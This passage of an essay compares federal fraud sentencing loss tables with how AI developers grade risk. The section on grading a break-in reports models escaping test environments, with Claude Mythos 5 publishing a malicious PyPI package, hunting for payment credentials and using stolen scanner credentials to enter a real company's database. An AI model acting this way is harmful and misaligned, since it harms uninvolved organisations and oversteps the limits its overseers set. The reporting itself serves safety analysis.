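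Courts had faced that second problem before *Banks*. Issa Diallo pleaded guilty to possessing counterfeit credit cards, which he had used to cause $160,000 in actual losses. In *United States v. Issa Diallo*, Judge Fuentes (2013) recounts that the government wanted to grade him on $1.6 million, the most he could have charged to the cards. The Third Circuit sided with Diallo because a card's limit does not by itself show how much he meant to spend. Under today's table, the two figures are 6 levels apart. In health care fraud, the government often bases a high intended loss on the amounts billed, even where insurers paid far less, according to Foley & Lardner's *Sentencing Guidelines*.

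The "greater of" rule, which uses the larger of actual and intended loss, also gives the same loss figure to very different offenses. Suppose one man tries to steal $1 million and gets nothing, another tries and succeeds, and a third means to steal $10,000 but foreseeably does $1 million of damage. The first case is all blame, the second is both blame and harm, and the third is mostly harm. The loss table ordinarily adds 14 levels for each, though some unfinished attempts get a separate reduction. A judge can still sentence the three men differently through a variance.

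### The Commission's repair and the Supreme Court's case

After *Banks*, judges in the Third Circuit calculated loss differently from judges everywhere else. The U.S. Sentencing Commission estimated that about 50 people a year had been sentenced there on intended loss before the ruling. Judge Krause (2023), in *United States v. Albert Upshur*, summarized *Banks* as holding that the table covered only actual loss because nothing in the guideline's text extended the word "loss" to intended loss. The Commission could therefore fix the problem easily by changing the text, and in an amendment that took effect on November 1, 2024, it moved the "greater of" rule and the definitions of actual and intended loss from the commentary into notes attached to the table.

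The amendment restored uniformity without settling whether intended loss is a good measure of seriousness. The Commission did not defend the measure, but wrote that it wanted consistent results in the meantime, might review the whole fraud guideline later, and was taking no position on how courts should calculate loss in the future.

Judges use the Commission's commentary throughout the guidelines, so the question of when they must follow it extends beyond intended loss. In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to follow commentary that interprets a guideline unless it violates the Constitution or a federal statute, conflicts with the guideline, or plainly misreads it. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a case about executive agencies, the Court said judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is "genuinely ambiguous". Appeals courts have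 since split over whether *Kisor* applies to the Commission. The Eighth Circuit, which covers much of the Midwest, has kept following the commentary on intended loss since *Kisor*.

The Supreme Court took up the dispute in *Beaird v. United States*, a gun case. Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance* (2026) explains that Kendrick Beaird got a higher sentencing range because a lower court treated his handgun's 17-round magazine as "large capacity". Beaird argued that the commentary had improperly widened the guideline. The justices agreed in April 2026 to decide only whether *Stinson* is still the right rule.

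The government also wanted the lower court's judgment thrown out, so the Court invited a private lawyer, Anthony Dick, to defend *Stinson*. However, the U.S. government (2026) argued in its brief that *Stinson*, read in light of *Kisor*, still frequently requires deference to the commentary.

The Court heard the case on October 13, 2026. The justices seemed skeptical of ending deference, and some worried about thousands of defendants asking for new sentences, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. But Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports Justice Neil Gorsuch's concern that a ruling for deference could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions against deferring to agencies. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for the case, *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025), listed no decision as of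 December 2, 2026. Baker Donelson, a law firm, expects one by June 2027.

Whatever the Court decides, judges will keep using intended loss, because the rule is now in the guideline's text. But the Commission left other parts of the loss calculation in the commentary, including the instruction to make a reasonable estimate and the special rule on response costs in computer crimes. If the Court rules against deference to the commentary, defendants could challenge those parts next.

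### Harm that nobody has a reason to write down

Both kinds of loss are sums of money. For its work on the 2026 amendments, the U.S. Sentencing Commission looked at what else fraud does to people. Its staff reviewed 1,197 case files from fiscal 2023 that had information on individual victims and recorded the kinds of harm 7,309 victims had suffered. They found psychological or emotional harm for 4 percent, bodily injury for 1 percent, social harm for 1 percent, and death and damage to reputation for less than 1 percent each. Another 4 percent of cases involved some other non-economic harm. Even with no overlap, these categories would total no more than about 13 percent.

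At face value, those figures support the loss table. If only one victim in twenty-five suffers psychologically, a judge who counts only dollars misses little of the harm.

But the staff were reading court documents, and the people who write those mostly record what their work requires. A probation officer needs to know how many victims there were, whether any suffered substantial financial hardship, and how much was lost, since the loss usually accounts for most of the offense level. Whether a victim stopped sleeping doesn't affect the loss calculation, so a busy officer has little reason to ask, and a victim filling in a form about money may never mention it. The 4 percent is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate, and the Commission's numbers aren't enough to tell how far above it the true figure is. The files may also be roughly right, because many frauds take small sums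 from people who get their money back from a bank. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by interviewing victims, but not by reading more files.

In December 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission published a proposal that would have added 2, 3 or 4 levels, with the number left open for comment, where a fraud caused substantial non-economic harm to one or more victims. The examples were physical harm, psychological harm, emotional trauma, invasion of privacy, and harm to a person's reputation or credit rating. The increase would have given officers a reason to ask about such harm. The Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* describes the package containing the increase as meant to reflect both the offender's culpability and the victim's harm.

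The Commission did not adopt the increase in 2026. There is a reasonable case against it. Most people who lose their savings to a fraud are distressed, so lawyers would have spent years arguing over which distress is "substantial", and the proxy would have become somewhat harder for judges to apply evenly. The increase would also have counted only as much as moving up one or two rows of the loss table. But if the Commission had adopted it, the share of files mentioning psychological harm would almost certainly have risen within a few years, with no change in what fraud does to people.

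### Grading a break-in by an AI model

Like a fraud sentence, a grade for harm from AI can rest on the harm done or the harm that could have been done. It can also rest on the harm a model adds to what people can already do. A judge doesn't ask whether somebody else would have defrauded the victim anyway, but AI developers ask a version of that question, because a model that repeats what is already in any library adds little danger.

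In 2026, developers had several real incidents to grade. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and revised the company's explanation of the first three.

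All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did.

The incident with the most detailed public record involved Claude Mythos 5. In the test environment, the model found a fictional company's instructions telling new developers to install a certain Python package from PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their software. The package didn't exist, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name for the company's machines to install. It needed an email address to register on PyPI, and it first tried to obtain a phone number so that it could get one. It tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that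 failed, it found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and uploaded three versions of the package.

The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model collected credentials from the scanner and used them to get into the company's database.

Measured by harm done, the incident gets a low grade. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the worst known result is unauthorized access to one company's database. That is far below California's $1 billion threshold and OpenAI's higher one. A federal court would still count some loss, because the rule on computer crimes includes the cost of responding. If the owners of the 15 systems spent a total of $100,000 on investigating and replacing passwords, the loss table would add 6 levels.

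That low grade exists only because someone looked for the incidents. Recorded harm depends on how hard people look for it, as it does with fraud victims. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins. The company's first search also missed a batch of test runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

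The grade for harm that could have been done is higher, perhaps moderate, but it depends on which fact the grader changes. If the package had been available for a week instead of an hour, it would have run on about 2,500 systems at the same rate of 15 an hour. But at least one of the 15 was a scanner that installs new packages automatically, so the rate might soon have dropped. If the grader changes the model's aim instead, a model trying to hurt the security company's customers might have done much more damage with the same credentials, but Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 pursued any goal beyond its exercise. Diallo's credit limit raised the same difficulty, because the largest possible harm is a poor guide to the likely harm.

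A court can only imagine how often a fraud would have succeeded, but Anthropic could rerun the exercise. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

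The reruns also showed how much a grade for harm done can depend on luck. In a separate incident, an internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Judged by what happened, it behaved best of the three that Anthropic studied closely. But when Anthropic reran the incident, the model kept attacking most of the time. Banks had the opposite luck, because he failed only when the broker's checks worked. In both cases, the outcome is a poor guide to the conduct.

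If graded by the harm the model added, the incident can get either the lowest grade or the highest, depending on the comparison. Anthropic described the techniques in its July incidents as basic, such as guessing weak passwords. A competent human hacker could have done all of it, so Mythos 5 added little to what skilled people can already do. But no human hacker was attacking that security company through that package, so the model added all of the harm compared with a world in which the test had never run.

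Each comparison suits a different decision. A company deciding whether to release a model to the public wants to know how much it would add to what criminals can already do, and most capability thresholds are based on that comparison. A company deciding how tightly to seal its test environments should count all the harm, because the attack would not have happened without the test.

Which incident ranks as the worst also depends on what is measured. In July, Anthropic said the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact. In four runs, that model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. In September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5 because of how the model had reasoned. It rated three models' transcripts on three behaviors, using a color scale from green to red, and acknowledged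 that the ratings were subjective. Mythos 5 got two reds and an orange, while Opus 4.7, which had done more damage, got one green and two yellows, partly because it had recognized that the company was real and had wrongly assumed that the exercise included it.

Those colors come close to a grade for blame, which is harder to assign than a grade for harm. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September it had changed its view of the models' motives in the same incidents. It concluded that this reasoning was biased toward whatever let the model continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on a model's own account. The federal definition of intended loss would fit Mythos 5 badly, since the model's purpose was to win the exercise.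 The test for actual loss fits better because it covers harm that a person reasonably should have known might follow, and Mythos 5 had written early in the run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

Only the verbal grade for misalignment risk went up. The incidents would not have moved any of Anthropic's capability thresholds, since the models were as capable afterward as before.

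### Persuasion, a harm without a tier

OpenAI has gone further. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risk areas its framework tracks. The first version, from December 2023, had included persuasion as one of four areas, on the theory that a model skilled at changing minds could do damage on a large scale.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking, which limit the framework to severe harms of a specific kind. It said it would instead address the problem through rules against using its products to manipulate political views and investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns. It also argued that many of the dangers of AI persuasion need solutions from society at large rather than from one developer.

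Those reasons are coherent. OpenAI's tiers exist to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, which works best for a harm that could arrive suddenly and kill thousands. Persuasion would do its damage gradually, across many people. If OpenAI had kept a tier for it, it would have had to decide how persuasive is too persuasive without a death toll or dollar figure to go by.

But the criteria decided the outcome, much as the definition of pecuniary harm keeps distress out of the loss table. A model that shifted an election, or persuaded many lonely people to hand over small sums, might never reach OpenAI's figures for severe harm. The loss table handles the small sums better because a judge adds up every theft in a scheme. If 10,000 victims lose $100 each, the total loss is $1 million. California's law, by contrast, counts only the harm from a single incident.

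OpenAI can still test how persuasive its models are and ban accounts that run influence campaigns, though its main framework no longer requires it to act on any persuasion test result before release. But OpenAI wrote its second framework partly to meet the EU's Code of Practice, which requires tiers for harmful manipulation, so the harm it removed from the main framework's grades should reappear in the second's.

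## Grades finer than the evidence

Even if everyone agreed that money was the right measure of a fraud, judges would still have to estimate the amount, and some of their estimates would be badly off. A scale has false precision when its grades are too fine for the evidence to support. A kitchen scale that displays tenths of a gram but whose readings vary by five grams is harmless, because the cook can ignore the last digit. False precision in the loss table matters to a defendant because each step adds two offense levels.

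### What a fall in a share price was worth

A judge can usually count the money missing from a bank account. The loss from a fraud on shareholders is much harder to measure, because it is a fall in the price of a stock that moves every day for many reasons.

Jamie Olis worked on tax planning at Dynegy, an energy company in Houston. In 2001 he helped arrange a deal that made a $300 million loan look like cash from the company's ordinary business. Dynegy's shares fell sharply after this became public in 2002. In 2003 a jury convicted Olis of securities fraud, mail and wire fraud, and conspiracy.

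The judge, Sim Lake, took the loss figure from one shareholder, the University of California's retirement fund, which had lost about $105 million on its Dynegy shares. The table then in force added 26 levels for a loss above $100 million. With the other enhancements, Olis was at level 40, where the range for a first offender is 292 to 365 months. The guidelines were still mandatory in 2004, and Olis got 292 months, a little over 24 years. The loss figure was only 5 percent above the threshold, and if it had been $99 million, the range would have started at 235 months.

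The method of calculating the loss was a bigger problem than the margin. In *United States v. Olis* (2005), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Olis had not caused all of the fund's loss, because shares in energy-trading companies fell after Enron collapsed in late 2001, and Dynegy had other bad news of its own. The court told Judge Lake to count only the part of the fall that the fraud caused, as courts do when they measure damages in shareholder lawsuits.

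To estimate how much of a fall in share price was caused by the fraud, economists usually take the drop on the day the news came out, subtract the drop in similar companies' shares that day, and multiply by the number of shares affected. They have to decide which day the market learned of the fraud, which companies are similar, and how many shares had changed hands at the inflated price. Two competent experts can decide differently and reach estimates tens of millions of dollars apart.

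At the resentencing in 2006, Judge Lake decided that he could not reasonably estimate the shareholders' loss, so he used an intended loss of $79 million, the tax that the deal was supposed to save Dynegy. This gave a range of 151 to 188 months. *Booker* had since made the guidelines advisory, and Judge Lake varied downward to 72 months. The defendant's sentence for the same deal fell from 24 years to 6. The new range accounts for 141 months of the 220-month reduction, and the variance for the other 79.

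### Rounding to the nearest $50,000

The thresholds are also imprecise. For the 2026 inflation adjustment, the U.S. Sentencing Commission multiplied every threshold by 1.36, because $1.00 in 2014 had the buying power of $1.36 in 2025. It then rounded the results, using rules it had adapted in 2015 from a law on civil penalties. The rounding unit is $5,000 for amounts above $10,000, $50,000 for amounts above $100,000, and $500,000 for amounts above $1 million.

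The rounding unit therefore jumps tenfold when an amount passes $100,000, and the adjustment for inflation took one threshold past that point. Prices had risen 36 percent, which brought the old $95,000 threshold to $129,200. Rounding to the nearest multiple of $50,000 made it $150,000, an increase of 58 percent.

A $140,000 fraud falls in the gap between the unrounded and rounded thresholds, so it adds 6 levels instead of 8. For a first offender at base level 7, rounding alone lowers the range from 18–24 months to 12–18 months. The same thing happened at a threshold a hundred times larger, where $9.5 million became $12.92 million and was then rounded to $15 million, so a $14 million fraud adds 18 levels instead of 20. Rounding moved the other thirteen thresholds by about 5 percent or less.

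Both large roundings favor defendants, so it is hard to argue that they hurt anyone. But the Commission was evidently content to draw the line at either $129,200 or $150,000. That is reasonable when drafting a table, but harder to reconcile with sentencing in court, where losses of $149,000 and $151,000 lead to ranges that start six months apart.

The rounding also narrowed the next tier up. The old $150,000 threshold rose to $204,000 and was then rounded to $200,000, so the tier that adds 8 levels now runs from $150,000 to $200,000, the narrowest in the table. If the Commission uses the same method next time, it will start from these rounded figures and carry the distortion forward.

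### How often an estimate lands in the right tier

Whether a tier is too narrow depends on its width compared with the usual error in the estimates. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed numbers.

Suppose that about two thirds of judges' estimates fall between half the true loss and double it. (The error is normal on a logarithmic scale, with a factor of two as one standard deviation.) Suppose also that true losses are spread evenly on that scale, with as many between $1 million and $2 million as between $2 million and $4 million.

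Let *a* be the width of a tier divided by the typical error, both in logarithms. The share of cases that land in the right tier is then 2[Φ(*a*) + (φ(*a*) − φ(0))/*a*] − 1, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. A typical step in the loss table is a factor of about 2.5, so *a* is 1.32. For tiers a factor of 6 wide, *a* is 2.58.

| Tier width | Levels per step | Cases in the right tier | Average error when wrong (levels) | Average error over all cases (levels) |
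|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2.5 | 2 | 46% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Factor of 6 | 4 | 69% | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Factor of 6 | 3 | 69% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Factor of 6 | 2 | 69% | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Widening the tiers puts many more people in the right one, but the average error hardly changes if each step is worth 4 levels instead of 2. On a logarithmic scale, tiers that span a factor of 6 are about twice as wide as tiers that span a factor of 2.5. The same mistake therefore crosses about half as many thresholds on average, but each crossing changes the result by twice as many levels. A smooth formula with no tiers, rising at the same overall rate, would also be off by 1.2 levels on average.

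Fewer tiers mean fewer disputes, because lawyers have a reason to fight over a loss only when the plausible figures fall on both sides of a threshold. But fewer tiers don't make the errors in sentences smaller. Only better loss estimates, or a table in which sentences rise less steeply with the loss, can do that. A less steep table also shrinks the differences in sentence between frauds that really are different.

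A typical error of a factor of two is too pessimistic for ordinary cases with good records. If the typical error is 10 percent, about 92 percent of cases land in the right tier with the narrow tiers and 96 percent with the wide ones, so widening them gains little. With a typical error of a factor of two, only about 16 percent of cases in the new tier from $150,000 to $200,000 would be placed correctly. The calculation also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If prosecutors' figures tend to run high, changing the width of the tiers will not correct them.

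### The proposal for eight tiers

In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed cutting the loss table from sixteen tiers to eight, to ease the burden on courts when a loss is near the line between two tiers. Its staff sorted everyone sentenced in fiscal 2024 by loss and divided them into five roughly equal groups. Those groups became the first five tiers, with thresholds at $15,000, $95,000, $250,000 and $1.5 million. Three more thresholds, at $9.5 million, $65 million and $250 million, separated the very large frauds. Each step would have added 4 levels, though the Commission put those numbers in brackets to invite other suggestions.

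Dividing the caseload into fifths is a natural way to spread people across tiers, but it doesn't reflect how well courts can measure losses. The tier from $95,000 to $250,000 would have spanned a factor of 2.6, and the tiers on either side a factor of about 6 each.

In every merger, the U.S. Sentencing Commission kept the points of the lower tier. Nobody would have moved up, and 46 percent of the people sentenced in fiscal 2024 would have moved down 2 levels. The Commission calculated that the mergers and the inflation adjustment together would have moved 66 percent down, including 20 percent who would have moved down 4 levels. Most of the argument that followed was about these reductions.

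Defense lawyers liked the wider tiers but disliked the 4-level steps. In the transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Hearing on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), Michael Caruso, a federal public defender in Miami, argues that wider tiers would better reflect how imprecise loss calculations are. But he expected the fights to move to the new thresholds and become more intense, since a lawyer will not readily give up an argument worth 4 levels. Federal defenders asked for 3-level steps, and Abraham Rein, who spoke for a group of practitioners that advises the Commission, asked for 2-level steps.

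Rein compared two people who differ only in the loss they caused, $95,000 for one and $96,000 for the other. Under the plan, a first offender at base level 7 would have had a range of 8 to 14 months for the smaller loss and 18 to 24 months for the larger. A judge following the guidelines can replace prison with home detention or other confinement outside prison at the lower range but not at the higher one. The table in force also has sudden jumps, but they are half as large.

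The Justice Department opposed the plan. Jeremy Sanders, of its fraud section, told the Commission that the plan would cut sentences for white-collar offenders without good reason. According to Benesch's *2026 Proposed Amendments To The Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department wrote that lower sentences would send the wrong message at a time when economic crime was hurting individual victims and public funds. Sanders also objected that a loss of just over $250,000 would bring the same increase as a loss of $1.5 million. Finally, he argued that wider tiers would save little work, because judges usually have to calculate actual losses anyway to order restitution, the repayment that offenders owe their victims.

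Judge Edmond Chang also made the last two points, on behalf of the Criminal Law Committee of the federal courts' policymaking body. He admitted that he had wished for a single tier from zero to $50 million in some securities fraud cases, but he described such cases as relatively rare.

The objection about restitution is weaker than it looks, because a judge orders restitution only for losses that victims actually suffered, which does not settle the intended loss. Federal law also lets a judge decline to order restitution when calculating the losses would complicate sentencing too much, and the loss tier is hardest to determine in those cases. Caruso said that lawyers rarely contest restitution. When he recently did so, the senior judge, appointed by President Clinton, said it was the first such dispute of his career. Sanders, who handles appeals, said he saw many such disputes.

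The objection to merging $250,000 and $1.5 million is stronger. When an embezzler's bank records show exactly what went missing, a court can tell those amounts apart, and merging them discards good information. The plan would have applied the same wide tiers to these cases as to cases where two expert witnesses disagree about the loss.

Claire Murray, a vice chair of the Commission, tried to separate the width of the tiers from the leniency of the sentences. She asked both men to imagine wider tiers with the levels set so that the average sentence stayed the same. For example, the merged tier from $250,000 to $1.5 million could add 13 levels instead of 12. People at the lower end would go up one level and people at the upper end would go down one. Sanders still objected to grading such different losses alike. Caruso suggested keeping 2-level steps, and Murray replied that this would change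 severity.

If severity had not changed, wider tiers would have reduced the number of disputes in a minority of hard cases and left the average error about the same. Most of the plan's effect would have come from lowering sentences. Imprecise evidence doesn't justify lowering them, though there may be other good reasons to, given how much harsher the table has become since 1987.

The Commission never voted on the plan. The transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's twenty-minute *Public Meeting* (2026) on April 16 shows that the inflation adjustment passed without discussion and that nobody mentioned the eight tiers. Publishing a proposal takes three votes and adopting one takes four, so the plan may have lacked a fourth, but the commissioners gave no reason. Bishop (2026), *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, reported that the panel declined to act on several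 more far-reaching changes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) does not list the loss table. The commissioners do plan a broad evaluation for the guidelines' fortieth anniversary, which could bring the idea back.

### Why tests rarely separate neighboring AI tiers

AI developers use far fewer tiers than the loss table has, usually one or two for each kind of risk. Even so few tiers can be falsely precise if the error in the evidence is large compared with the width of a tier, and the evidence about what an AI model could help someone do is much weaker than the evidence about a theft.

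Sampling error is the simplest part of the problem. Suppose one model would pass 60 percent of all possible tasks of a certain kind and another would pass 70 percent. A tester would need about 350 independent tasks for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Exercises with human participants are far smaller. In the test of Mythos 5.2 with bacteriophages, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 93 percent.

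Tests also tend to have too few hard tasks near the top of the scale, where the thresholds are. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, so its top is about eleven times its bottom. On a scale built like the loss table, with tiers a factor of 2.5 wide, the interval would span more than two and a half tiers. METR had too few long tasks to estimate the upper end precisely, and writing longer ones is slow and expensive. A test that a model nearly always passes, like Anthropic's manipulation exercise, shows only that the model's ability is above the level it tests.

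A model also usually scores higher when testers give it better tools, more attempts and a larger budget, so a low score may understate what it can do.

More and better tests could reduce all of these errors, but they still wouldn't measure the harm directly. A capability threshold describes real help with a real weapon, which nobody can ethically test, so developers have to judge how much the results on substitute tasks indicate about the danger. Two models on either side of a threshold can therefore produce evidence that looks much the same.

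### OpenAI drops two of its four levels

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded each tracked risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The company could release a model whose risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could keep developing one whose risk was High or lower. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said that Low and Medium had played no practical part in its work under the framework.

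In August 2024, OpenAI graded its model GPT-4o as Low risk in three areas and barely Medium for persuasion. Staff had to decide whether some test results fell just above or just below a line. The grades were more precise than the evidence supported, but the choice between Low and Medium didn't affect the release, because OpenAI could release a model at either level.

The Commission's plan to merge two loss tiers would have changed the recommended sentences of thousands of people. The main difference is that OpenAI merged two grades that led to the same action, so no model's treatment changed. For the same reason, the merger didn't make the remaining decisions easier. The boundary below High is as hard to judge as before, and more depends on it than on any other line in the framework that a model has reached. The merger also removed a possible early warning, since a model's move from Low to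 Medium showed outsiders that it was getting closer to High. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide such a warning without adding a tier.

### Grading by what a developer cannot rule out

When the evidence can't show which side of a threshold a model is on, the developer needs a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic used one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy then sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", and the third level, ASL-3, required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had been able to do for every earlier model.

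In one test, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of 5 would mean significant extra risk and that anything up to 2.8 was acceptable. The result was below both figures, but each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50 over 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 over 12). Both extremes are unlikely, but with margins this wide, a result of 2.5 is poor evidence that the true ratio is under 2.8.

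The decision makes sense if one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the loss from leaving the safeguards off if it has, and *N* the loss from applying them if it hasn't. To minimize expected loss, a developer should apply the safeguards when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*N*. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should apply them whenever *p* is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* must be above one half.

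A judge in a fraud case uses a probability threshold of one half to decide the loss. It would be wrong for a court to adopt the 5 percent rule, because it would lengthen prison terms for losses that probably never happened. An unnecessary safeguard is a much smaller wrong, since it mainly annoys researchers whose legitimate questions are blocked and costs the company some money.

OpenAI followed the same reasoning in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This makes the grades harder to interpret, because a model in the higher tier may have the dangerous ability, or its developer may have been unable to rule that ability out. Once most new models are in the tier, the label no longer distinguishes them.

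Developers also don't apply the rule everywhere. In June 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, despite its doubts. The difference may be justified, since the policy had changed and the company may have thought the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was small enough. But Anthropic did not publish a probability or a cost ratio for either decision, so an outsider can't tell whether it demanded more evidence in 2026 than in 2025 or had more evidence of safety.

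### Whether two assessors would give the same grade

A grade is reliable if people who independently assess the same evidence arrive at it. In 1992 Pamela Lawrence and Paul Hofer of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, tested the federal guidelines this way. They gave probation officers identical facts about a drug conspiracy and asked them to calculate the defendants' offense levels. The officers had the same manual and training, but their answers differed widely because they drew different conclusions about how much of the conspiracy's dealing each defendant was responsible for.

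The evidence for AI tiers is much thinner, and it comes from disputes rather than experiments. In summer 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed over the early warning threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic reversed its answer on the main threshold within a day by counting the future models it expected. Reasonable people will disagree most about the models closest to a threshold, so neither case shows carelessness. Developers also attract the most scrutiny when they release those models.

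Under the same assumptions as the misgrading calculation, two assessors who make independent errors of a factor of two will put the same case in the same tier roughly 35 percent of the time when tiers are a factor of 2.5 wide, and roughly 58 percent when tiers are a factor of 6 wide. AI tiers are wider, which makes agreement more likely, but the errors are probably larger too. In practice assessors also aren't independent. METR read Anthropic's argument before giving its own view, and an assessor who starts from the developer's conclusion will tend to agree with it more often than the evidence warrants.

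### Grids of likelihood and severity

Some organizations grade risks on a grid, with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a color or grade in each cell. The EU's Code of Practice allows developers to express risk estimates this way. Using a grid seems like a modest use of weak evidence, since the assessor only has to choose between words such as "unlikely" and "likely".

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical grid of this kind can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many very different risks end up in the same cell. Worse, a grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher grade.

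In an example adapted from Cox, a grid divides likelihood at 50 percent and severity at 500 deaths. A risk below both lines is low, a risk above only one is medium, and a risk above both is high.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Grade | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 650 | Medium | 65 |
| B | 35% | 400 | Low | 140 |

Risk B has more than twice the expected harm but the lower grade. Both risks lie on a line along which severity falls steadily as likelihood rises, from 750 deaths at a likelihood near zero to no deaths at 75 percent. Every risk on that line that the grid grades as medium has fewer than 125 expected deaths, and every one it grades as low has more. An assessor who used the grades to rank a medium risk on the line against a low one would always be wrong, which is worse than choosing at random.

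Grids do worst when severe outcomes are rare and common ones are mild. AI risks mostly follow that pattern, from engineered pandemics to everyday chatbot errors. Adding more rows and columns reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Cox proved that every top-grade risk can be larger than every bottom-grade risk only if no top-grade cell shares an edge with a bottom-grade cell, because risks on either side of an edge can be almost identical. Every grid with more than one grade still has edges where nearly equal risks get different grades. An assessor who has numbers for likelihood and severity can avoid the reversals by multiplying them and reporting the result as a range. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the range may be so wide that it covers most of the grid.

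## Gaming at the thresholds

An honest mistake about a loss can land on either side of a threshold. But the people who supply the figures usually care which side, and those with some choice over a figure can steer it. If enough of them do, cases pile up just to one side of the threshold. Economists call this bunching, and it can show in the data even if nobody admits to steering.

### What one dollar is worth

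A first offender at base level 7 whose fraud cost exactly $2,000,000 gets 14 more levels for the loss, which makes the sentencing range 37 to 46 months. One more dollar of loss adds another 2 levels and makes the range 46 to 57 months, an increase of nine months at the bottom and eleven at the top. The defense lawyer therefore has a reason to look for losses to exclude, and the prosecutor has a reason to look for losses to add.

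The U.S. Sentencing Commission anticipated this problem when it wrote the first guidelines. In the introduction to its manual, the Commission (2001) explains that neighboring levels overlap to discourage needless litigation, such as a fight over whether a fraud took $10,000 or $11,000. For a first offender, the sentencing range is 37 to 46 months at level 21 and 41 to 51 months at level 22. A judge who thinks 44 months is right can impose it at either level, so neither side gains much by arguing over one level.

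Overlap between neighboring sentencing ranges softened the effect of crossing a line when each row of the fraud table was worth one level. Since 2001 each row has been worth two levels, so an offender who crosses a line skips the neighboring level and lands in a range that barely overlaps the old one. For example, the ranges of 37–46 and 46–57 months share only one month, and only the lowest rows overlap by more than that. In exchange, the wider rows left judges with fewer lines to rule on.

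Judges can vary from the range, so a dollar of loss that crosses a threshold matters less than it did before 2005, but it still changes the judge's starting point.

Neither side has to lie to gain from a threshold. If the threshold is $2 million and accountants could defend any loss figure between $1.5 million and $3 million, the defense can propose $1.9 million and the prosecution $2.1 million, each with a respectable method. The lawyers only need to look at the table before they choose the method.

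### The pile at 280 grams

The best evidence that lawyers influence a measurement in federal court comes from drug cases rather than fraud cases. The thresholds there bind judges more strictly than any in the loss table, because Congress has set mandatory minimum sentences for drug trafficking that depend on the weight of the drug. A judge can go below these minimums only in a few situations, mainly when the defendant has little or no criminal record and tells investigators everything, or when the defendant helps prosecute someone else.

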